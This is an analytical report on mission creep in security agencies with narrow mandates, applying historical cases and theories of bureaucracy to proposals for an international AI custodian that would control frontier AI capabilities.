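# Mission creep in security agencies with narrow mandates, and whether an AI custodian would follow

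## Narrow mandates and the proposal for an AI custodian

A mandate is the set of purposes, subjects (the people, firms or materials an agency may deal with) and powers (what it may do to them) that a law, treaty or order gives to an agency. The Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat for the United States government, has a strong power because a slaughterhouse may not operate unless inspectors are on site. Few people find this alarming, because the inspectors have no say over banks or newspapers.

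Legislatures write narrow mandates for powerful agencies because they want protection from some danger without creating an office that could turn its powers on political opponents or on the legislature itself. Those powers often include secrecy, searches or a veto over private business. James Madison described the difficulty in 1788, while defending the proposed American constitution, when he wrote that a government has to be able to control the governed and that something has to oblige it to control itself. A narrow mandate partly addresses this by limiting a strong power to a small field and giving courts, auditors and journalists a text against which they can check what the agency does. It can also win votes, since a legislator who would refuse a general power of search may accept one that covers only smuggled plutonium.

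The drawback of a narrow mandate is that dangers do not always take the form its drafters foresaw. An agency with such a mandate will eventually meet a case just outside it that looks as bad as the cases inside, and somebody then has to choose between leaving the case alone and stretching the mandate. Continued stretching without a matching public decision is usually called mission creep.

### The case for a custodian

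Several writers on AI governance have proposed a bargain of this kind for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One national or international body would have exclusive control over the most dangerous AI capabilities and would leave the rest of the technology alone. "AI custodian" is this report's name for such a body, which goes by other names in the proposals.

The argument for an AI custodian starts from capabilities that seem too dangerous to leave to anyone who can pay for them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of possible bodies, pointed to systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals, solve problems in synthetic biology, or scan code for weaknesses that an attacker could use against infrastructure. It also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of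 performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more firms will be able to afford training that only a handful can afford now.

Loss of control is a separate worry, and for some writers the main one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI far more capable than people could permanently disempower humanity, and that developers are not on track to prevent this. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of this outcome.

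Competition makes restraint harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes companies that want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety but cannot because their rivals would overtake them. A single project would have no rivals and so would not face this pressure.

Many people who find this reasoning persuasive still fear a monopoly over all advanced AI. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published two notes on the subject through Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One, *An international project to develop AGI*, favours an international monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which MacAskill means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He wants the monopoly so that its holders are able to slow down. Yet he lists concentration of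 power among his main hesitations, and he insists that no single country should end up in control, for fear of a world dictatorship. A more everyday worry is that billions of people already use AI, so a body that controlled all of it would influence medicine, schooling and the news.

MacAskill proposes a narrower mandate in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He argues that earlier proposals, including his own, were too blunt, because a ban on all frontier development outside the project would stop the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. He would limit capabilities that pose major risks, permit those that are generally beneficial, such as AI for cancer screening, and subsidise those that help society cope with the risks, such as AI for forecasting. He expects companies to accept this more readily, since they could still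 do cutting-edge research and profit from it. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race, because they would get many of the benefits anyway.

Proposals for a monopoly over the dangerous part of a technology are older than AI. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic work and leave the safe uses to states and firms. One attraction was that inspectors would not have to guess at intentions, because any uranium enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation in itself. The Soviet Union would not accept the version that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes proposals for an AI monopoly as descendants of these plans and warns that they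 face some of the same obstacles.

Scher and colleagues, writing from within the safety camp, also reject a joint project to build superintelligence. They say that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, and that an international body would know no better than a company. The case for a custodian that develops dangerous AI itself assumes that a careful holder can keep it safe, an assumption that isn't needed to justify a custodian that only licenses and forbids.

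### How the proposals word their scope

Ho and colleagues sketched a scientific commission, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to develop and share advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. None is explicitly a custodian, but the collaborative comes closest, and they cite the Atomic Development Authority as one precedent for it. They word the scope loosely. The standards organisation should "focus primarily on advanced AI systems that pose significant global risks", and they concede that these will be hard to identify, since a model at the frontier a year ago is now both outdated and widely available.

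The proposal for the collaborative calls for "a clear mandate and purpose", so that its members do not spread dangerous systems while trying to share useful ones. But the protective uses it suggests for the collaborative's technology range from repairing security holes in critical infrastructure to detecting disinformation campaigns. Disinformation is very different from nerve agents, and a body that looks for it has to make judgements about speech. The paper lists possible functions and is not a charter, so one example should not be given too much weight, but the list of protective uses was already long before anyone had founded the institution.

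MacAskill's narrow note has much tighter wording. Under Forethought's proposal, the international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that meet both of two conditions. The run must exceed a threshold of computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a calculation. It must also aim at AI that can "meaningfully automate ML [machine learning] research and engineering or chip design", or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies "like engineered pathogens". MacAskill lists automated AI research first because he thinks it is what would make progress too fast for institutions to follow.

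He offers two ways to put this into law. Companies might need permission for every run over the threshold, which the project would grant to trusted laboratories that accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Or the law might only ban producing the prohibited kind of system, without requiring permits. He calls the permit scheme more restrictive and the plain ban riskier. Permits would also give the custodian more power in practice than it needs to protect its monopoly, because it would see every large run and could refuse even harmless ones.

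Someone also has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and the phrase about engineered pathogens gives an example where a strict mandate would give a list. MacAskill accepts the vagueness, pointing out that financial fraud is illegal even though no statute can specify every way of committing it. The comparison is partly fair, but independent courts decide what counts as fraud, and his note, which he describes as work in progress, does not propose a similar court for AI.

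His other note shows how much a few words can matter. It contains a plain-English treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that built an international network of communications satellites. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text lets them train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the organisation approves and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Forethought's draft also lets the organisation change the threshold. Treaty amendments and other listed major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but changes to the threshold are not on the list. An ordinary majority could therefore change it, and the United States would hold at least 52% of the votes. This may well be an oversight in a rough draft, but finished charters have oversights too.

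The draft agreement from MIRI is far more detailed. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This is a prohibition more than a custodianship, since the coalition would not build the forbidden thing either. But its standing agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would have much of a custodian's power over everyone else's work. Its scope has several parts:

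- **Training.** Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal unless the agency makes an exception. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility.
- **Research.** The ban covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or would undermine verification. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Application-specific work, for instance on drug discovery or climate modelling, stays open.

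Much of this can change after the agreement is signed. Dangerous AI activities, the central category, "may be elaborated and modified" through the work of the Technical Body. The agency's head, the Director-General, may alter the training thresholds, the size of a regulated cluster and the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Slower technical revisions can also be vetoed. A change to the agreement's purposes or governance needs a formal amendment, which takes effect when the Council reaches consensus. The other parties may recommend amendments but have no vote.

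Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this flexibility. They would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy, even though its relationship to capability changes over time. By the estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² in a little over four years to keep out equally capable models. The mandate would have the same purpose but apply to far more people. Lowering the ceiling further would eventually require monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable, and they want to restrict research on better algorithms partly to avoid this.

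The double veto is a serious constraint because two rival powers would both have to want a permanent change, but it protects the other parties only as long as the rivals disagree. Scher and colleagues mention "overzealous actors" who might impose misguided restrictions, and they list narrowly scoped authority among the safeguards for any new domestic powers. They answer the charge that their plan could enable authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, since it may leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a reason to create the agency, but it gives no assurance that the agency would stay within its mandate.

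### Two questions about limits

There is real doubt about technical separability, the degree to which dangerous AI capabilities can be isolated from harmless ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that regulators often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, which is why governments too have fallen back on computing thresholds. Forethought says the narrow monopoly could fail on technical grounds if the rules missed a dangerous capability, or if a third party turned a permitted model into a prohibited one with a little more training. *The Closing Window* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, governments would have to monitor the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones, down to small clusters of chips, and that containment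 "may prove prohibitively difficult".

Others think partial separation is enough. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals for AI arms control often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities that states would want to limit and could verify, because broad bans are hard to police. MacAskill likewise expects that very few companies could afford runs above his threshold, so inspectors could watch each of them closely.

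If dangerous AI capabilities cannot be reliably separated from harmless ones, as the pessimists believe, a custodian would need a broad mandate from the start, and that mandate would have little room to expand. Mission creep becomes a concern in the more hopeful case, where a reliable test separates the two and the founding treaty limits the custodian to the dangerous ones. The custodian would still have staff, a budget and inspectors in the large data centres. Its political masters would have other problems to deal with, and any of them could ask it to take on something else.

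## What counts as mission creep

The phrase "mission creep" dates from the American intervention in Somalia. In December 1992 the United States sent troops there to protect food deliveries during a famine and a civil war. On 12 February 1993 the journalist Christopher Burns reported that the operation had "unofficially widened its role" to include work such as rebuilding houses, digging wells and setting up police forces. He wrote that officials called this mission creep, so people inside the operation must have been using the phrase already. The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* identifies his story as the term's first appearance in the English-language press, and Word Spy's *mission creep* has the same passage as its earliest citation.

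Somalia has been the standard example ever since, but it fits the term imperfectly because two of the largest changes to the mission came from public votes. According to the official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, the first force seized weapons only where the safety of relief convoys required it. On 26 March 1993, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 814, which gave a successor force the task of securing the whole country and stressed disarmament. American agencies had drafted the text, and the senior American diplomat in Mogadishu later recalled that they had coordinated every comma. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Pull Out of Somalia*, a September 1993 critique of the mission, dated the end of its limited phase to that vote.

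On 5 June the militia of the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed killed twenty-four Pakistani peacekeepers. The next day the Council passed Resolution 837, which authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including arrest and trial. Later changes were smaller and harder to see. A committee of deputy officials in Washington made what the Joint Chiefs' history calls "a series of incremental adjustments". In August a special operations force of 440 arrived to capture Aideed, and in September it began to focus on his lieutenants.

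On 3 October, eighteen Americans died in one of its raids. Beech (1996) recounts in *Mission Creep*, a US Army monograph, that President Clinton later told the parents of three of the dead that news of the raid had dumbfounded him. Yet Clinton had ordered the deployment, his administration had strongly supported the UN resolution, and the press had covered several earlier raids.

### A definition

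Mission creep is the widening of an agency's work beyond its founding mandate without a deliberate public decision proportionate to the change. The decision has to be deliberate because many small steps, each chosen by someone, can add up to a change that nobody chose. It only has to be proportionate because agencies adjust their work all the time. For example, a meat inspector doesn't need an act of Congress to check a new kind of sausage, but would need one to start arresting people.

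An expansion of an agency's mandate is authorised if the competent legislature or treaty parties openly debated and adopted it, even if it was unwise. In 2008 Congress gave the Food Safety and Inspection Service responsibility for catfish, which another agency already covered, and Congress's own auditors repeatedly criticised the duplication. The expansion was still authorised, and voters who disliked it knew that Congress was responsible.

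Beech defines mission creep more narrowly, as an expansion that adds tasks "which directly conflict with the intended military and political outcomes". This suits a study of a military failure, but it is less useful for a general inquiry because it makes creep harmful by definition, leaving no room to ask whether a particular case did harm.

Adam Siegel drew finer distinctions in a 1998 study summarised by The Week. In task accretion, forces take on tasks necessary for the original objective, while in mission shift they adopt tasks that expand the mission. A mission transition is an unclear or unstated move to new objectives, and a mission leap is an explicit choice to change them. A leap by the competent legislature is an authorised expansion, and an unstated transition is among the clearest cases of creep. Most arguments are about accretion, because an official can describe almost any task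 as necessary. Digging wells fits a famine relief mission fairly well, but creating a police force fits only if food will not reach people without one, which may have been true in Somalia.

### What mission creep is often confused with

An agency can grow a great deal without mission creep. If Congress doubled the number of meat inspectors and they went on inspecting meat, their mandate would be as narrow as before. John Kirby, then the Pentagon's spokesman, made the same point about Iraq in 2014 when he said that mission creep is "about the mission itself" and has nothing to do with the number of troops or flights, timelines, or even intensity.

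But growth can contribute to creep. The Week notes that one stated purpose of the Iraq airstrikes was to protect American personnel, so each additional adviser on the ground created more reasons for airstrikes. The deployment grew from a planned 300 troops in June to more than 1,000 by mid-August. Theories of expansion address why agencies grow and whether growth tends to widen their mandates.

Mission creep concerns an agency, while function creep, in the broad sense, is the use of a tool or data set for purposes other than the one that justified it. The legal scholar Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper analysing it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this account, the change must be hard to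 notice while it happens, and people have grounds to contest it because a series of ordinary-looking steps has produced a different kind of system.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticizes definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so repurposing them is normal and people should expect it to infringe rights. This is a fair warning to anyone who designs safeguards, although repurposing can be objectionable even if it is normal.

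The two kinds of creep can occur separately. If a health ministry collects vaccination records and the police later use them to find suspects, that is function creep, even though the ministry's own work has not changed. Giving the agency that collects information a narrow mandate therefore does not guarantee that the information will be used narrowly.

Bureaucratic drift is implementation that departs from what the legislature intended. It overlaps with mission creep, but an agency can also drift by doing too little, as when inspectors stop visiting factories that the law requires them to visit. An agency can also creep without drifting, if the legislators are privately happy for it to exceed the law they passed.

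Something close to drift happened in the week before the Mogadishu raid. Administration spokesmen announced on 27 September that the United States had moved away from the goal of capturing Aideed. According to the Joint Chiefs' history, commanders in Somalia received no new guidance, so they went on fighting him. Their work now went beyond the announced policy, but only because the policy had narrowed.

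Political scientists also have terms for institutional change that don't specify who approved it. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen described several in 2005, including layering and conversion. Layering means adding new duties while keeping the old ones. Conversion means turning an existing institution to a new purpose. The International Monetary Fund, which governments founded to maintain fixed exchange rates, went through something like conversion in the 1970s when it turned to lending to developing countries. Either process can happen through a public vote or quiet reinterpretation, so a change that counts as layering or conversion isn't necessarily mission creep.

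### Four ways a mandate can widen

A mandate can widen along four dimensions, and the meat inspectors show how different these are:

- The purposes pursued. Inspectors whose job is to keep meat safe start checking whether the slaughterhouse pays its workers properly.
- The items or people covered. Inspectors of beef and pork take on catfish, with the same aim and the same methods.
- The powers held. Inspectors who could only stop a production line gain the power to search managers' homes.
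- The uses made of what is collected. Staff lists that inspectors gathered to trace an outbreak of food poisoning go to the immigration authorities.

Someone who checks only one dimension can miss a change in another. If a law lists the inspectors' powers but doesn't cover their records, a journalist who compares the powers of 2006 with those of 2026 will find no difference, even if much of the government now reads the records. Purpose is the hardest dimension to contain, because a new purpose usually gives an agency a reason to cover more people and keep more information.

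Coverage can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it, for example when cheaper computation brings more firms above a fixed training threshold. This is not mission creep as defined above, because the agency is still following its original mandate, but it can affect the firms in much the same way. Lowering the threshold, by contrast, is a decision, and its legitimacy depends on who makes it and how.

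### Three tests

Someone who suspects mission creep can ask who decided on the new work, how openly they decided, and whether the founding justification still covers it. The legislature or the treaty parties have the best claim to decide, and an agency that extends its own mandate has the weakest. A decision is open if people outside the agency could learn of the proposal and object before it took effect. Resolution 837 does well on who decided, since the Security Council voted for it, but less well on openness. The Council adopted it about a day after the ambush, and neither the chairman of the Joint Chiefs nor his deputy could remember seeing the final version sent to New York.

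The founding justification is the reason that persuaded people to grant the mandate. It helps determine how big a public decision new work needs. A published notice may be enough if the original reason plainly covers the new work. Otherwise, the agency is asking for a new grant of power, and someone should make a new case for it.

This test is easy to cheat by stating the justification very broadly. The Week complains that even the supposedly limited aims of the 2014 airstrikes, humanitarian help and the protection of Americans, could justify practically anything. One remedy is to check what a law's sponsors said when they needed votes, since they had a reason then to describe the law modestly.

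The US Secret Service is a good case to try the tests on. The Treasury set it up in 1865 to catch counterfeiters, who by common estimates had made at least a third of the paper money in circulation. In 1894 its agents began guarding President Grover Cleveland part-time, under an informal arrangement. After an assassin shot William McKinley in 1901, Congress informally asked the service to protect presidents, and by 1902 it was doing so full-time. Congress voted money for this work in 1906, but the service had no permanent legal authority to do it until Harry Truman signed a law in 1951.

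In 1894, the Secret Service and the White House decided between themselves, with little publicity, that the service would guard the president. The service had been founded to keep the currency sound, which did not justify the new task. Presidential protection therefore began as mission creep. It became an authorised expansion in stages, and hardly anyone now wants the service to return to its 1865 mandate. The change was also layering, since the service still pursues counterfeiters.

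Approval afterwards was worth less than approval beforehand would have been, because by 1906 Congress could not refuse the money without taking away Theodore Roosevelt's guards. It still rejected some of what the service had taken on, though legislators can narrow a mandate for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 1908 Congress stopped the Treasury from lending Secret Service agents to other departments, after borrowed agents had helped to prosecute members of Congress for land fraud.

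Suppose a hypothetical AI agency is created by law to prevent bioweapons uplift, meaning help from an AI model that enables someone to make a biological weapon they otherwise couldn't. The agency may test any frontier model before release and block models that provide uplift until their developers fix them. Developers must also send it records of users who seem to be trying to make a pathogen. Two years later, fake recordings of candidates spread during an election campaign, and a minister asks the agency's director whether her testers could look into those too. They have the access and the skills, so she issues guidance that interprets "catastrophic misuse", a phrase in the law, to include attacks on the democratic process.

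A minister and an official made this decision, and neither can amend the law. Publishing the guidance would be better than hiding it, but the legislators who created the agency had no chance to reject the change. Their original justification for the agency also applies poorly to election disinformation. They accepted a veto over software releases because a single release might lead to a very large number of deaths, and because biologists can check fairly objectively whether a model's instructions would work. Disinformation does its harm across many messages, and officials would have to decide which political claims are false while the ministers above them are running for office.

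The agency's purposes have widened, and its coverage has grown from the few models that are good at biology to every model that can write a persuasive paragraph. If it searches its user records for propagandists, the uses of those records have widened too. Its powers are unchanged, but the same clause that gave it a veto over pathogens, which seemed tolerable, now gives it a veto over tools for political speech.

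If the legislature held hearings and amended the law instead, the expansion would be authorised, and its opponents could fight it at the next election. If the director added only chemical weapons on her own authority, most of the founding justification would still apply, and a public notice giving legislators time to object might be proportionate. Detecting disinformation was already on Ho and colleagues' list of protective uses, so the leap to it is less contrived than it may look.

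### The judgement in the word "creep"

"Creep" is a loaded word. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among its connotations, and finds the literature unclear about exactly what is wrong with creep. The diplomat Richard Holbrooke, recalling debates in the Clinton administration, called mission creep "a powerful pejorative". He said that people never clearly defined it, and that they used it "only to kill someone else's proposal".

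Koops has a kinder view of such labels than Holbrooke, who thinks they shut discussion down. Drawing on argumentation theory, Koops suggests that people who call something function creep are claiming that an apparently smooth development contains a change in kind, and are demanding a debate about it. An episode in Somalia supports both views. In early September 1993 the American diplomat in Mogadishu proposed a wider hunt for Aideed's lieutenants and a major sweep through the city. General Joseph Hoar, who commanded American forces in the region, replied that unless the UN operation changed its strategy or its command, American troops would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep". He was certainly trying to stop the proposal, but he also gave reasons, among them that sweeps would only move the weapons around, and the disaster came within a month.

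Research on companies and charities suggests another reason for caution, because whether a change counts as drift can depend partly on how it is presented. *Anchors aweigh*, a management journal article, defines "mission drift" as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. A summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2019) of research co-written by Matthew Grimes gives the example of Google, which began with a mission to organise the world's information and later entered robotics and biotechnology. Because Google coordinated these moves, people saw them as intentional additions to its existing identity. Perception may be all that matters for a company, but an agency with coercive powers is bound by a legal text. Good public relations can make an expansion of the agency's role look planned even if nobody with the authority to plan it did so.

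The fairest way to describe a widening is to start with neutral words like "widened" or "took on", and to state which of the four dimensions changed, when, and who decided it. The word "creep" can wait until the tests have shown that no proportionate public decision took place. Even then, it is a criticism only of how the change came about, and whether the new work did more good than harm needs separate evidence. For example, Secret Service agents began guarding presidents in 1894 without a mandate from Congress, which funded the work from 1906 and permanently authorized it in 1951. People who think the arrangement was always sensible can accept that account, as can people who think Congress should have voted first.

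## Why mandates widen: agencies, politicians and crises

In 1901 Congress asked the Secret Service to protect presidents, so the push to widen the agency's work came at least partly from outside. Popular complaints about bureaucracy usually assume instead that officials expand their own agencies while legislators fail to notice. Social scientists have worked out both explanations in some detail. A legislature can keep a mandate narrow by watching the agency more closely if ambitious officials are the cause, but this won't help much if the legislators themselves are.

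### Officials who want larger budgets

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of the ambitious official. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what a senior official might want from the job: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, an office that is easy to manage and the ability to change things. He argued that all of these rise with the agency's total budget, so an economist can treat officials as if they were trying to maximise it, much as a firm maximises profit. He thought this held even for public-spirited officials, since doing more good also takes money. His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, made the argument famous.

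In Niskanen's model, an agency has two advantages over the legislature that funds it. It offers a whole year's output for a whole year's budget instead of selling its service by the unit, so the legislature can only accept or reject the whole package. The agency also knows what the service costs, which the legislature does not.

A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Its equations take the form that Miller and Moe (1983) used in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* to restate the 1971 model. In the example, Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature, so the first is worth 99, the next 97, and so on down. They cost 40Q + Q², so the first costs 41, the next 43, and so on up.

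The best output for society is the one where value exceeds cost by the most. The difference is 60Q − 2Q², which peaks at 15 inspections. Those are worth 1,275 and cost 825, leaving a gain of 450.

The agency wants the largest budget it can get. The most the legislature would pay, 100Q − Q², keeps rising until Q reaches 50, but the agency must be able to deliver what it promises, so the budget has to cover the cost:

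100Q − Q² ≥ 40Q + Q², which simplifies to Q ≤ 30.

The agency therefore offers 30 inspections for a budget of 2,100, which is what they cost. The legislature accepts because it is no worse off than it would be with no inspections at all. Output is twice the efficient level of 15, and the last fifteen inspections cost more than they are worth (the thirtieth costs 99 and is worth 41), which cancels the gain of 450 from the first fifteen. An auditor would still find no waste, because the inspectors are all working hard and each inspection is done at the lowest possible cost.

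If the service is cheaper, the agency wastes money. At a flat cost of 40 per inspection, it could afford to deliver 60, but the legislature's valuation stops rising at 50 inspections. The agency therefore delivers 50, collects 2,500, spends 2,000 on inspections and has 500 left for surplus staff or comfortable offices.

None of this is mission creep, because the agency in the model has only one product. Growth of this sort is common in real governments. *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, an essay by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, recounts that the original American departments were tiny and that the State Department began with nine employees besides the Secretary. Most of the growth in federal employment before the Civil War took place in the Post Office, which hired more people to carry more mail.

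The model does suggest a motive for widening, though, when the agency has stopped at 50. More of the same service will bring in no more money, so an agency that still wants to grow must either raise demand for its service or find something new to supply. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time raising demand, for instance by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the country has to meet whatever it costs. He did not derive a search for new functions, so anyone who uses his model to explain mission creep is adding that step.

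He might even have welcomed some of it. He thought competition kept agencies efficient, and he complained about "severe constraints" on new agencies and on new outputs from existing ones, which protected each agency from the others. By that reasoning, an exclusive mandate leads to overspending because it gives the agency the monopoly that its bargaining power depends on. Drafters who use narrow mandates to keep every agency in its own field therefore also prevent other agencies from offering the legislature the same service for less money.

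The model's weak point is its assumption that the legislature announces the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the official choose. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the result holds only if the agency can practise perfect price discrimination, charging its sponsor the full value of every unit. Niskanen's partial answer was that legislatures work through committees, which attract members who care unusually strongly about the service, such as farm-state members on an agriculture committee. The full legislature often can only accept or reject what the committee sends it.

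Miller and Moe replied that this answer shifts the blame from the agency to the committee. If a keen committee can force a large budget through, the committee has the power and the agency benefits. They added that studies of budgeting had often found appropriations committees stingy. In their own model, a committee bargains with the agency, and budget-hungry officials do not necessarily produce too much. The outcome depends mainly on how the legislature organises itself and supervises the agency. In the example above, a committee that knew the costs could insist on 15 inspections for 825.

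### Territory, interesting work and independence

Anthony Downs, an economist who consulted for the RAND Corporation, came closer to a theory of mission creep. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he wrote that each agency tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy connected to its functions. The borders of these territories are unclear because agencies' work overlaps. For example, a meat inspector's job becomes harder or easier depending on which drugs another agency lets farmers give to cattle. Downs thought turf wars, which look like petty jealousy, may be rational attempts by an agency to protect itself from decisions that others make without consulting it.

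On this account, officials may expand their agency's work simply because they want to do their existing job properly. This motive is more sympathetic than empire-building, which makes the expansion harder to stop. Each step into a neighbouring field has a respectable justification based on the agency's original purpose, and brings the agency next to more fields.

Downs also described how a mandate might stretch without anyone at the top intending it. Officials interpret orders to suit themselves, their section or a policy they hold sacred, and these distortions can accumulate as an order passes down the ranks. He thought that agencies become more efficient as they age but also care more about preserving themselves, and that they widen the scope of their functions.

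But the same paper also gives many reasons why agencies might not widen their mandates. Downs called inertia a rational response to most proposals for change, because changing the habits of a large organisation takes so much effort. He also thought that agencies sometimes draw their policies too narrowly to avoid fights over territory. Much depends on who works there. Climbers want power, income and prestige, and will take on whatever brings promotion. Conservers want security and convenience, and oppose nearly all change. Zealots are devoted to a narrow cause, advocates to their organisation, and statesmen to society as a whole. An agency full of conservers would presumably leave its mandate alone, while one full of zealots would refuse unrelated work but press hard for anything that served the cause.

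That flexibility makes the theory difficult to test, since almost any behaviour fits some mixture of officials. Downs published the hypotheses in 1964 without their supporting arguments, which he kept for a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Evidence was also scarce. In *"Imperialism" in Bureaucracy* (1966), an early attempt to explain why agencies try to take over each other's work, Matthew Holden conceded that nobody had yet collected systematic data for the purpose.

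Niskanen and Downs both treat an agency as a single person with desires. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy asked which people inside it gain when it grows. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he questioned whether officials benefit from every budget increase. A larger budget is partly a collective good, because an official who fights for it shares the benefits with colleagues who did nothing. Much public money also just passes through an agency to pensioners, contractors or local councils. If a pensions ministry's budget rises because there are more pensioners, its senior staff get more work and may not benefit at all.

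In Dunleavy's alternative, the bureau-shaping model, senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their organisation. They would rather work in a small, elite office near the centre of power than run a huge organisation where many things can go wrong. Dunleavy expected them to willingly hand routine work to separate agencies or private contractors.

Something like this happened in Britain from 1988, when the Next Steps programme moved much of the civil service's routine work into semi-independent executive agencies. For *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed senior civil servants about the reform and judged Dunleavy's model a significant advance on budget maximisation, but flawed. Ministers wanted the reform too, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whose preferences produced it.

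If Dunleavy is right, mandates change selectively. Officials take on interesting new problems that ministers care about and drop dull ones, so an agency's purposes may change without its budget or staff growing. A legislature that looked for mission creep in the budget figures would then miss it.

Wilson took the argument further in *Bureaucracy* (1989), which drew on decades of research into police forces, armies, regulators and schools. He thought that agency heads prize autonomy, meaning a field of work with few rivals and little political interference. They like larger budgets, but not if they have to give up independence to get them. A prudent head will therefore look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight off anyone who tries to take over the agency's own. Such a head will also be wary of work that differs greatly from the agency's central task or that would turn some of its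 supporters against it.

Wilson's favourite example was the Federal Bureau of Investigation. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it from 1924 until his death in 1972, did not want it to enforce the drug laws. The work would have brought money, staff and headlines, and the FBI already had investigators all over the country, so a budget maximiser should have wanted it. But drug cases depend on informers and undercover purchases, and dealers can afford large bribes. The FBI's reputation rested on honest agents who solved cases, and one corruption scandal could have harmed the bureau more than any number of arrests would have helped it. The FBI acquired general jurisdiction over drug offences only in January 1982, when Attorney General William French Smith gave it a share of the Drug Enforcement Administration's work.

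The case is strong evidence against the idea that agencies always want more responsibilities. But it does not show that an agency that values its independence will respect its mandate, since Hoover also expanded political surveillance during those decades. A director who wants autonomy has reasons to refuse risky, conspicuous work, but may be more willing to take on secret work that pleases presidents and makes the agency harder to discipline. The FBI's reluctance ultimately made little difference, because its political superiors wanted it in the drug war.

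### Do officials profit from growth?

Parts of Niskanen's theory are easy to check. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection of appraisals edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, gathered much of the early evidence. On the whole, it supported the modest claim that agencies habitually ask for more money. It gave much weaker support to the claims that they usually get it or that their officials benefit personally.

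Pay is the clearest test, since salary comes first on Niskanen's list of motives. In a 1989 article, *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap examined whether federal officials earned more when their agencies grew, and found at most a weak link. This is unsurprising, because a common pay scale sets most civil servants' salaries by grade and length of service. A growing budget can therefore raise someone's pay only indirectly, mostly by creating senior posts to move into.

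A weak link between agency growth and pay doesn't refute Niskanen, because he also listed power, reputation and the ability to make changes as motives, and these are harder to measure. It also doesn't mean that legislatures control their officials. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, treated low productivity and low accountability as the real problem of the federal workforce, and both can occur in an agency that never grows.

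The simple version of the theory also fits later history poorly. In the 1980s and 1990s several governments cut their departments' staff and budgets, and Dunleavy argued that oversupply could not be a necessary feature of bureaucracy if a change of political will was enough to end it. A defender of Niskanen can reply that officials may push for growth even when politicians push back harder. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less alarming and shifts attention to the politicians.

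### Politicians who load tasks onto an agency

A legislator or president with a new problem has a reason to give it to an existing agency, which already has offices, staff and legal powers. A new agency needs a law, a budget and a year or two to hire people. A good reputation makes an existing agency even more attractive. These advantages are enough to explain many new duties without any ambition on the agency's part.

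Politicians can also have less innocent reasons for widening a mandate. Cuéllar (2009), in *“Securing” the Nation*, studied the Federal Security Agency, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1939. The year before, Roosevelt had failed to get a cabinet department for public welfare. Congress then grudgingly gave him limited powers to reorganise the government, and within about three weeks he announced that he would use them to put half a dozen bureaus concerned with health, education and economic security in a single agency.

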